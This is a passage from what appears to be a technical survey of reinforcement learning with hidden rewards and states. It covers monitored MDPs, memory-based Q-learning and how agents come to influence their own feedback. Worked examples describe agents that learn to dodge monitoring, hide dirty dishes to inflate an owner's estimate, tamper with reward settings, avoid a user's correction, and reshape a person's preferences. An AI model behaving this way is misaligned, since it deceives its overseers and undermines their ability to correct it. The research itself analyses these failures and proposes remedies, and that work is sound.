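Even this game has too many policies to try one by one. With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. The algorithm instead relies on diminishing returns, meaning that each useful response the assistant adds to its repertoire helps less when the repertoire is already good. Existing methods can optimise quickly under this condition, which is how the algorithm guarantees 63% of the best fixed pair's reward.

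The person and the assistant also have to learn at compatible speeds. In the proof, the person rarely changes policy and the assistant adapts quickly, using a separate learner for each action the person might take. Over T rounds, the pair's total shortfall from the 63% benchmark grows like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new policy through a sequence of actions, the total grows like √T, and halving the average takes 4 times as many rounds. It is an open question whether they can reach that rate without a code.

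Each round of this game is a single exchange with no later consequences, so the proof doesn't cover the long sequences of actions that Q-learning is meant for. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions under a fixed preference to future work.

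## Learning when rewards or states are partly hidden

The robots in the earlier examples usually knew which state they were in, and the people judging them had seen what they did. A robot in a real home can't count on either. While its owner is at work, nobody scores the dishes it washes. A closed dishwasher looks the same whether the dishes inside are clean or dirty. An owner who comes home to an empty sink may praise the robot without knowing where the dishes went.

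These cases cause different problems for Q-learning. An unseen reward leaves a gap in the data. An unseen state makes the agent average over situations it should distinguish. A judge with a partial view supplies a reward at every step, but some are wrong.

### Paying to see a reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues studied the simplest case in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which they first presented at a workshop in 2016. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay a cost c to see the reward. It earns the reward either way. It aims to maximise the total reward, seen and unseen, minus the costs it has paid.

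The fence robot learned which colour the owner wanted from one answer. An agent usually learns much less from seeing a single reward. Suppose a robot has two ways of folding shirts and knows that the first satisfies the owner 60% of the time. The second has worked in 5 of 10 trials. One more success would raise that to 6 out of 11, or 55%, so the robot would keep using the first method whatever the result, and the next trial has no value by itself. But three successes in a row would raise it to 8 out of 13, or 62%, and the robot would switch. An agent that values each trial separately therefore stops testing too early.

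Optimism and posterior sampling never lead the agent to look at the reward, because looking has a cost c under every candidate reward. They never led the fence robot to ask for the same reason. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule for problems in which actions have no later consequences. The agent estimates how many looks in a row would change its choice of action, then compares their total cost with the expected loss from never looking again. In simulations, this rule never quite beat the other methods, but it was more robust to different costs.

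The cost also slows learning in the worst case. Normally, the total loss over n steps grows like √n, because trying an option that is almost as good as the best one adds almost nothing to the loss. When every observation adds c to the loss, however close the options are, the total grows like n^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

An agent that knows the transitions can avoid some of these reward queries. Every game of chess starts from the same board, so the reward for being there can't affect any decision. On a track that forks only at the end, the agent should query the reward only in the two states after the fork. In an example from *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018), the track forks early, and the agent should query the reward in every state because every reward bears on the first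 choice. Krueger and colleagues expected avoiding queries this way to be hard for Q-learning, which has no model of the transitions.

### Adding a monitor

In many homes, the robot can't simply buy a look at the reward. It may have to wait for the owner to return or carry out the task in a room with a camera. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe such cases by adding a second process to the MDP. A monitored MDP consists of:

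- an environment, which is an ordinary MDP with a reward rᵉ;
- a monitor, which has its own states (such as whether the owner is at home), its own actions (such as calling the owner), and its own reward rᵐ, which is negative if monitoring has a cost;
- a monitor function, which gives the agent either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "no reward seen".

At each step, the agent chooses an environment action and a monitor action. Its environment action can also change the monitor's state, for instance by taking it out of the camera's view. The agent aims to maximise the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, including every rᵉ it doesn't see. The monitor affects what the agent sees but never changes rᵉ, so spilling water on the floor is equally bad whether or not the owner is at home.

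### Why a missing reward is not a zero

Q-learning needs a number for its target, and the easiest choice is to replace an unobserved reward (⊥) with 0. Parisi and colleagues show what goes wrong using an example with three states, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B earns −10 on one leg and 2 on the other, and a round trip between B and C earns −1 and 1. The agent can ask for monitoring on any move without penalty.

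The actual rewards total −8 for the trip between A and B and 0 for the trip between B and C. But an agent that counts ⊥ as 0 can ask for monitoring only on moves with positive rewards. The trips then appear to total 2 and 1, so the agent travels between A and B forever. It learns to avoid supervision, without being rewarded for doing so, because its update rule counts unseen penalties as 0.

Parisi and colleagues compared five versions of Q-learning on a grid of nine cells, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and each monitored step subtracts 0.2. In one task, the agent can ask for monitoring. Another task adds cells with a penalty of −10. In the hardest task, the agent has to press a button in one corner to switch monitoring on or off. Each version ended up with the same policy in all 100 of its runs.

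| How the agent handles ⊥ | Asking | Asking, with penalties | Button, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Skips the update | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Keeps separate Q-tables for rᵉ and rᵐ and maximises their sum | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Keeps separate Q-tables and gives rᵉ priority | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Fills the gap from a reward model | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

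The agent that counted a hidden reward (⊥) as 0 walked through the penalty cells unmonitored. The agent that skipped the update when the reward was hidden learned only about monitored steps. It kept giving up reward for monitoring that it no longer needed, and in the button task it moved at random whenever monitoring was off.

With separate tables, the agent can keep learning about monitoring costs when it can't see rᵉ, but combining the tables is difficult. In one cell of the button task, the safe route scored best in the table for rᵉ, while a short cut through the penalties scored best in the table for rᵐ because it would have ended the monitoring costs sooner. Neither route scored best when the two tables were added, and the agent walked into a wall. Giving rᵉ priority avoided that conflict, but the agent then never made the detour to switch the monitor off.

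The successful version keeps a running average R̂ of the rewards it has seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average at every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) + rᵐ + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

The state s combines the states of the environment and the monitor, and the action a combines their actions, while sᵉ and aᵉ are the environment's parts alone. Because R̂ doesn't depend on the monitor, a penalty the agent saw while the owner was at home also counts when the owner is out.

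Parisi and colleagues prove that this version converges to an optimal policy under four conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The agent can get from any combined state to any other.
- For every environment state and action, there is some situation in which the agent can see the reward.
- The monitor is truthful, so it shows either the correct reward or ⊥.

The agent must also meet the usual requirements on exploration and step sizes. It then sees each reward infinitely often, so R̂ converges to the true average, and the rest of the argument is the same as for any reward estimate that converges. Convergence took up to twice as long as for an agent that saw every reward, and the difference was largest when rewards were noisy.

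Truthfulness is a hard condition to meet when the monitor is a person, and it can fail even without human error. For example, if software limits every displayed reward to between −1 and 1, as is common in reinforcement learning, the trip between A and B appears to earn −1 and 1, just like the trip between B and C.

### Exploring without seeing the reward

The proof assumes that the agent keeps exploring, but standard exploration methods can stop too soon. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent initially values both coins highly and goes to the nearer one. If it hasn't pressed the button, it doesn't see the coin's reward, so its estimate stays high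 and it returns to the small coin forever.

Their method keeps exploration separate from Q-values. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and picks the least-tried pair as a target. It heads for that target if

log t ÷ N

is above a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of times it has tried the target. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. With a threshold of 1, an agent explores after 10,000 steps if it has tried some pair 9 times or fewer. After a million steps, the figure has risen only to 13, so exploration takes up less and less of its time.

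To find its way to a target, the agent learns a separate table for each state-action pair, using the Q-learning update with a reward of 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The agent can always see this artificial reward, so it can learn these tables even when rᵉ is missing. This takes more memory, since a world with 36 state-action pairs needs 36 tables of 36 entries each.

Parisi and colleagues tested the method with five kinds of monitor, running each experiment 100 times. It was the only method to find the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. Optimism worked best when the environment was deterministic and every reward was visible, but hiding nonzero rewards at random half the time was enough to make it converge to worse policies.

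### Rewards that nobody ever sees

Some rewards may never be visible. If the laundry room has no camera and the owner never goes there, the robot can't learn by exploring whether its work there is good. Many different reward functions then fit everything it could ever observe, and the best policy may differ between them.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) aim for the policy that does best if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. They call this the minimax-optimal policy. If no reward is permanently hidden, it is the optimal policy.

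An agent can't tell at first whether it has failed to see a reward because the reward is always hidden or because it has been unlucky. If it is optimistic, it may keep returning to the laundry room forever. If it assumes the worst too early, it may never find out that the owner sometimes looks in. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode:

- In an "optimise" episode, the agent assumes the lowest possible value for every reward it has never seen. It adds bonuses for uncertainty about everything else and follows the best policy for those values.
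- In an "observe" episode, it earns an artificial reward for trying actions whose real reward it has never seen. This artificial reward shrinks as attempts fail.

After n failed attempts, the highest plausible chance of seeing the reward next time is 1 − e^(−k/n), where k sets the confidence level. At k = 3, this chance is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

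The theory uses a different schedule, in which all the observe episodes come at the start. With high probability, the agent is then within ε of the minimax-optimal value except during a number of steps that grows no faster than

S × A × H ÷ ( ε³ × (1 − γ)⁵ × ρ )

up to logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that is visible at all. If that chance falls from 100% to 5%, the bound becomes 20 times larger. Kazemipour and colleagues show that the dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100,000, so it is no guide to how long training will take.

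The algorithm outperformed Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling's exploration method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. In one task, some cells had a permanently hidden penalty of −10, and the monitor showed the remaining rewards only 5% of the time. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells, while the earlier one kept visiting them because nothing corrected its random initial estimates. An agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps.

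The agent learns the transition probabilities and calculates its Q-values from them, which ordinary Q-learning does not do. Like other pessimistic agents, it can miss good rewards, and it never finds out whether the worst case was the real one.

### From the rooms people see to the rooms they don't

Unlike a table, a neural network can estimate a reward that the agent has never seen from similar cases. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, combined a deep Q-network with a reward network. Their simulated robot waters eight plants in a room of 100 cells, earning 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. A table would have to cover more than 10²¹ states.

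In one experiment, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. In theory this problem has no solution, because the owner might not want the plants in the right half watered. The robot still watered both halves properly, and its reward network was as accurate on the right as on the left.

They then put cacti in the right half, where watering one earns a reward of −1. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although they looked different to it. Nothing in its training data showed that the difference mattered.

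Making the agent more cautious helped. They trained 500 reward networks on the same data and repeatedly drew ten of them, each time improving the policy against only the worst few. This training used a method from game theory instead of Q-learning. In a room with several unfamiliar kinds of plant, the ordinary agent watered one kind about four times per episode, though this figure varied widely between runs. The cautious agents watered that kind about a fifth as often and watered familiar plants slightly more than the ordinary agent did.

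Assuming the lowest possible reward in the unseen half would also have protected the cacti, but the ordinary plants there would have dried out. Using disagreement between networks is less wasteful, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that all the networks share.

### When one observation hides two states

In the next example, the robot sees every reward but not the whole state. A dishwasher contains either dirty or clean dishes, and its closed door looks the same either way. If the dishes are dirty, running the machine earns 1 and unloading it earns −1. If they are clean, the rewards are reversed. Running the machine always leaves the dishes clean, and after unloading, the machine always ends up with dirty dishes in it. A robot that alternates between the two actions earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9.

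A Q-learner that sees only the door has two Q-values to learn. Suppose that while exploring, it runs the machine 80% of the time, regardless of what happened before. The dishes are then clean 80% of the time. Running the machine earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 on average, and unloading earns 0.6. The Q-values converge:

- unloading is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6;
- running the machine is worth −0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.8.

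The robot therefore always unloads. After the first step the dishes are always dirty, so it earns −1 every time. Its table predicts a total of 6, but it gets −8 or −10, depending on what was in the machine at the start.

If the robot had explored mostly by unloading, it would have concluded that it should always run the machine. When a robot mistakes two states for one and keeps learning from its own changing behaviour, it can swing between the two conclusions, so its estimates can oscillate forever.

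The estimates settle if the agent explores in a fixed way. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (Kara, Saldi and Yüksel, 2021) reports that Singh and colleagues proved this in 1994 for an agent that uses only its latest observation. The agent has to choose actions at random, giving each a nonzero probability, and the hidden state has to have a single long-run distribution under that behaviour. But the proof didn't identify what the limiting Q-values mean. In the dishwasher example, they are the correct values for a world in which the dishes are clean with probability 0.8 at every step, whatever the robot did last.

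The robot can solve the problem by remembering its previous action. The dishes are clean if the robot has just run the machine and dirty if it has just unloaded them. Q-learning with this one-step memory gives the right action a value of 10 and the wrong one a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

### How much a longer memory helps

Kara and Yüksel (2021) generalise this in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality*. Their agent treats its latest N + 1 observations and N actions as the state and applies the ordinary Q-learning update. They prove that the Q-values converge to the optimal ones for an approximate version of the problem. In this version, the belief about the state N steps ago is always the long-run distribution of states during exploration, and it is then updated using everything in the agent's memory. The agent never has to calculate this belief, because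 the averaging in Q-learning has the same effect.

The step size for each table entry has to be 1/k on its kth visit. The usual condition on step sizes isn't enough. If a hidden state alternates at every step, an agent could satisfy that condition while learning only on odd-numbered steps, and it would converge to values based on only half of the steps.

The learned policy's performance depends on how much the starting belief still matters after N steps. Suppose two agents start with different beliefs about the state but receive the same observations and take the same actions. If the difference between their beliefs shrinks to zero, the process has filter stability ("filter" is the engineering term for the rule that updates the belief). This can happen because the influence of past states on the current state fades or because the observations are informative.

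Suppose someone else has a 10% chance of flipping the switch on a lamp in the next room at each step. If the robot assigns probability p to the lamp being on, that probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p a step later, so the gap between any two beliefs shrinks by a fifth. The robot also has a 20% chance of seeing the lamp at each step, which closes the gap. So on average, the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 per step.

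Kara and Yüksel prove that once the memory is full, the expected loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

2R ÷ (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ Lₜ

where R is the largest size of any reward. Lₜ is the expected gap after N more steps between the agent's correct belief, starting from step t, and the belief that its memory implies, under whichever policy makes this gap largest. If the robot earns 1 for acting correctly on the lamp's position and −1 otherwise, this comes to at most 160 × 0.64^N at γ = 0.9. The largest possible loss is 20. A memory of 5 steps guarantees a loss of at most 17, which is hardly useful, but 10 steps bring it down to 1.8.

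The table grows just as quickly. The robot can see the lamp on, see it off or not see it. If it has two actions, a 10-step memory has about 181 million possible contents. The amount of experience needed also grows exponentially with N. With step sizes of 1/k, the bound that Kara and Yüksel cite is multiplied by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, for every step added to this robot's memory. They note that learning can be much faster with other step sizes, but a table will be practical only for short memories.

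This method has a limitation when the reward is uncertain. Unlike the lamp, a fixed preference never changes, so two beliefs about it don't converge with time alone. If the owner explained in January that the dishes matter, a robot that remembers only its last ten steps has lost that information by February. A fixed preference also violates the theorem's condition that the hidden state has a single long-run distribution. A short memory suits hidden facts that change or that the robot can often check, but the robot needs a belief or some other lasting record for something the owner says only once.

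An agent that can calculate its belief can round it and use the rounded belief in a table, as described earlier for the value of the dishes. Kara and colleagues support this approach with a proof for continuous states. They treat rounding as a kind of partial observation and show that, under mild conditions, Q-learning on rounded states approaches optimal behaviour as the rounding becomes finer. But the agent has to keep returning to every rounded state, so if the hidden preference never changes, training has to start afresh many times with different owners.

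Many practical systems use a recurrent network, which compresses the history into a list of numbers that it updates at each step. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan studied Q-learning on this kind of summary in *Convergence of Regularized Agent-State-Based Q-Learning in POMDPs* (2025). "Regularized" means that the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random. The paper proves that the Q-values converge under mild conditions, but the limit again depends on how the agent behaved while exploring.

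Randomness can reduce the damage from a poor summary. In the dishwasher example, the 1.2 difference between the two Q-values would lead a typical regularised agent to unload 77% of the time instead of always, reducing its average loss per step from 1 to 0.29. Choosing at random would lose nothing, and remembering the last action would gain 1 per step, so the bonus for randomness is a poor substitute for the missing information.

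### Judges who see only part of what happened

A person can also lack information that the agent has. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when people compare clips after seeing only part of each one. They assume that a person works out what probably happened, estimates the total reward from that, and prefers the clip with the higher estimate. If the designer fits a reward model as though the person had seen everything, the agent learns to maximise the person's estimate. In one of their examples, an agent installing software hides the error messages, and the person prefers that clip to one that shows them.

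The household robot can run into the same problem. Say that washed dishes are worth 10, that washing succeeds 80% of the time, and that after a failure the dirty dishes stay in the sink where the owner can see them. An owner who finds the sink empty is 90% sure that the dishes are clean and so estimates the reward at 9. The robot has three options:

| Behaviour | True reward | Owner's estimate | Overestimate | Underestimate |
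|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the dishes and put them away | 8 | 7.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hide the dirty dishes in a cupboard | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Wash the dishes and leave them on display | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving clean dishes on display creates clutter, which the owner can see and which reduces the reward by 0.5. Hiding the dirty dishes gets the highest estimate, although it is worth nothing. If the robot could not hide them, it would leave clean dishes on display, which impresses the owner more than putting them away but is worth slightly less.

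Lang and colleagues call these two errors deceptive inflation and overjustification, and they prove that there are no others. The argument is short. For any policy,

estimate = true reward + overestimate − underestimate

The agent's policy has the highest estimated reward. If its true reward is lower than the best policy's, then its reward must be overestimated by more, or underestimated by less, than the best policy's. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive, and the result holds whether Q-learning or a policy gradient found the policy.

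A designer who knows how people form their beliefs can correct for some of this. The designer can then use the comparisons to infer the average reward of everything that could have produced what the person saw. In the example, the owner's reaction to an empty sink shows only that 0.9 × (value of clean dishes) + 0.1 × (value of hidden dishes) is 9. The values could be 10 and 0, or both could be 9. More comparisons of empty sinks won't separate the two values, but showing the owner clean dishes on display would, because the owner can then judge them directly. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback sometimes determines the total reward up to a constant, but that in other realistic cases some ambiguity always remains.

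A monitored MDP marks each missing reward with ⊥, so the agent knows where to use its reward model. An owner with a partial view always gives a number, and the data don't show which numbers are wrong. The wrong numbers violate the truthfulness condition, so the proof for Q-learning with a reward model doesn't apply.

### When rewards and states are both hidden

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues note that a problem can have both hidden rewards and hidden states, but their proof assumes that the agent sees the state. Kara and Yüksel's proof assumes that it sees the reward. The two methods can't simply be combined, because whether someone is watching may depend on the part of the state that the agent can't see.

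In the dishwasher example, suppose the robot explores by running and unloading equally often. The dishes are clean half the time, so each action earns 0 on average. Suppose also that the owner sees what the robot does on 90% of the steps when the dishes are clean, perhaps because that is when people want a plate, but on only 10% of the steps when they are dirty. The rewards the robot sees for unloading then average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and those for running average −0.8. A reward model whose only information about the dishes is the closed door learns these averages and applies them to the steps that nobody watched. As a result, the robot values unloading at 8, always unloads, and earns −1 per step.

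The robot's averages are biased because of which steps the owner happened to watch. Every reward it received was correct, and it would eventually have received plenty of examples of each action in each hidden state. More data would only increase its confidence in the wrong averages.

Not every combination causes this. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's watering robot could see only a window around itself, which often left out part of the room, and it saw rewards in only half the room. It still did well without memory. The hidden part of the room affected where the robot should go next, but the reward for watering depended on its current cell, which it could always see, so its reward network had the information it needed.

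In principle, a belief state can handle both hidden states and hidden rewards. The agent keeps a probability for every combination of state and candidate reward, and treats a missing reward (⊥) as one more observation. For example, if the owner usually watches when the dishes are clean, then ⊥ makes it more likely that they are dirty. This approach requires an accurate model of when the owner watches, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

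Two simpler remedies work for the dishwasher. If the robot's reward model and Q-table both include its previous action, it can tell clean dishes from dirty ones, and the uneven watching no longer matters. The owner can also watch at random times. Both observed averages then approach their true value of 0, but the robot still needs to remember its previous action to choose the next one correctly.

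## Influence over the feedback and acceptance of correction

The dishwasher robot's reward estimate went wrong because of which steps its owner happened to watch. An agent that learns its reward while it acts can also create such a bias itself, because its actions help determine whom it asks, what those people see and whether they can correct it. Q-learning favours the actions with the highest value, whether they earn more reward or lead to a reward that is easier to earn.

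### Two parents and one Q-table

Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a gridworld about a child choosing a career. The agent starts in a 4 × 3 grid, with money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. Its father is one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker reward, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward. Both rewards subtract 0.1 every turn, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

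The agent learns which reward to pursue by entering a parent's square, and the first answer is final. If it asks neither parent, it gives each reward a probability of one half. The Q-table covers 36 combinations of belief and location. The agent explored with ε = 0.1, took at most ten steps per episode and used a step size of 1/n on its nth visit to each state-action pair. Armstrong and colleagues ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up.

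To judge the results, they had to decide which parent is right, and they chose the mother because the agent would meet her if it followed a default policy of walking east. They then compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, which pursues whatever the mother would say. The set-ups differ only in what the agents know beforehand about the parents' answers.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Nominal value | True value | Counterfactual agent's value |
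|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents always agree, on either career with equal probability | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent's reward becomes the banker reward only if it hears her answer, so it makes a five-turn trip to ask a question whose answer it already knows.

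In the second case, either parent would say "doctor", and the standard agent has this information. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would earn 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the agent doesn't ask, the money still counts for half of 10, which leaves 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 after one turn. The agent therefore never asks, and it earns −0.1 under the reward that either parent's answer would have set.

The third agent asks its father because he is nearer. When the parents agree, it earns 5.2 on average, but when they disagree, it pursues the wrong career and earns −0.3, for an overall average of 2.45. This figure depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the default policy had been to walk west, the father would have been right and the same behaviour would have been worth 5.2.

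The Q-values approached the correct values for the objective in all of these results, so Q-learning did not fail, and more training would only have made the behaviour more reliable. Including the belief in the state let the agent plan for what it would learn, but it also let the table record that visiting one parent leads to a reward function that yields more than the one reached by visiting the other.

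### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues describe a reward-learning process as a rule that gives each candidate reward R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h of actions and observations. The average reward function after that history is Σ P(R | h) R. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of this average is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and riggable otherwise.

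A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the history is merely evidence about those facts. In symbols, with μ for the possible environments,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The gridworld contains all three kinds of process. If the mother says banker and the father says doctor, the agent chooses its reward by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. It is also riggable if both say doctor, because asking nobody leaves the banker reward with a 50% chance. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each reward has a 50% chance whether the agent asks the mother, the father or nobody, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can still influence it, because its choice of parent determines the reward whenever the parents disagree. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process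 is uninfluenceable.

An unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that makes it earn 1 if its opponent wins instead. The process is unriggable because, whether or not the agent takes this action, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win. The agent will take the action because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

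Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one with the same average reward after every history, and so the same optimal behaviour. However, the matching process can contain rewards that nobody wants. For the third gridworld case, they construct one whose reward is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor if both parents say banker, and 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor if the parents disagree. When the mother says banker, these two situations are equally likely, and their average is exactly the banker reward. But the first reward penalises becoming a doctor whenever both parents favour banking, so the converse doesn't make an unriggable process safe.

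The other main theorem is about policies that sacrifice reward with certainty, meaning that some other policy is guaranteed to earn more under every reward the process could settle on. The pointless trip to the mother is an example, since going straight north earns 0.4 more under both rewards. An optimal agent with an unriggable process never does this. If the process is riggable, its rewards can always be relabelled, without changing its structure, so that the optimal agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

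### Asking what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain the counterfactual agent, which illustrates a general remedy. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence that reward. If it is told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write one, but it gains nothing by doing so.

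To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a default policy π and defines the reward in each environment as

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h)

The sum runs over the histories that the default policy would produce. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so the result is uninfluenceable.

This replaces the original difficulty with two others. The designer has to choose a default policy, and in the gridworld that choice determined which parent was right. The agent also has to work out what people would have said in a situation that never happened. That was easy with two parents and a known list of possible answers, but in general it requires a model of the environment and of people, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't learn.

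Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, its designers must settle in advance what counts as evidence about the reward, down to what "asking" and "parent" mean. People can then still give new feedback, but they can't change how the agent interprets it, even if they discover that the interpretation is wrong.

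### Optimising the current reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) consider agents whose reward people can update at any time. They use "reward tampering" to mean an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. The agent might change the reward function itself, or distort the information that the function receives, much as the household robot did when it hid dirty dishes from its owner.

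In one example, an agent in a gridworld can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines the reward for each rock pushed there, and another the reward for each diamond. Each setting is either +1 or −1. People want only diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip either setting by standing on a particular tile. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds.

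Knowing more about the hidden state doesn't remove this incentive. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a no-go result for agents that only maximise expected reward in a POMDP. Its set-up includes a shutdown action that earns 0 forever and a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the best honest policy earns at most 10, while tampering earns more than 0.9 × 2 ÷ 0.1 = 18, even if the tampering step itself earns nothing.

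One solution, which Everitt and colleagues trace back to work by Schmidhuber in 2007, is to score all future states with the reward function the agent has now. If Θₜ stands for the settings at time t, an agent choosing at time k maximises

Σ R(sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(sₜ; Θₜ)

The agent then gains nothing directly from giving itself a more generous reward later. It could still have an indirect reason to interfere, because a changed reward will change its later actions. This matters only if the agent takes that change into account when it plans.

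| Agent | Behaviour with the rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Optimises the current reward and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Optimises the current reward and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor tampers, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about a fixed true reward | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

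Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to the agent's reward, while some versions of SARSA may plan for them. The Q-learning target is computed as if the agent will always take the best next action according to its current table, so it doesn't account for the agent's aims changing. But this only helps if the rewards in the target are current too. If a replay buffer keeps old rewards as the agent received them, its data will link standing on the right tile to higher rewards, and Q-learning will learn to stand there. Relabelling the whole buffer removes that link, so it also helps to prevent tampering.

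An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function won't protect that function from accidents or prepare for a correction it could have predicted. The proof requires that the reward function doesn't directly affect the world and that it scores only the state, not the reward settings. An agent that treats corrections as evidence does prepare for them, but it has an incentive to get more evidence, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. The agent's model of how people give feedback may also be wrong for feedback it has tampered with.

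### When the person really changes

The cases so far assume there is a correct reward, which the agent can learn or avoid learning. Carroll and colleagues study cases in which the agent changes what the person wants. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. Each action can change θ as well as the state, with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

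In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the first recommendation, which earns −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the system scores every step by what Bob wants at the time, the total is already 100 after three steps, and converting him is the best policy for any longer period. If doing nothing earns 0, a Q-learner would convert Bob whenever γ is above 0.5, even though his feedback would be sincere at every step.

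A designer could instead score everything by Bob's original preferences. That would protect him if he started out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he started out believing them, the system would keep him a believer and would even convert him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because if the system keeps Bob in the same state of mind, he will express the same preferences again.

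Serving a person's original preferences can also lead the agent to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, and he will be unhappy at every step.

Lowering the discount factor removes some of these incentives, because influence often takes time to increase the reward. It can also create new ones. A recommender system that optimizes only the next step's reward will always choose clickbait, because it gets the click immediately and loses the user's trust only later, while a system with a longer horizon will avoid it.

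Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them. One objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system, which resembles the counterfactual remedy. A system with this objective would not aim to help people improve their preferences, and it would still push the poet into poetry. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

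This problem is deeper than the one in the parents' gridworld, where Armstrong and colleagues could treat the mother as right and measure how much the agent lost. The best policy under each of Bob's two reward functions scores badly under the other, so there is no agreed standard for measuring a loss.

### Evidence from language models

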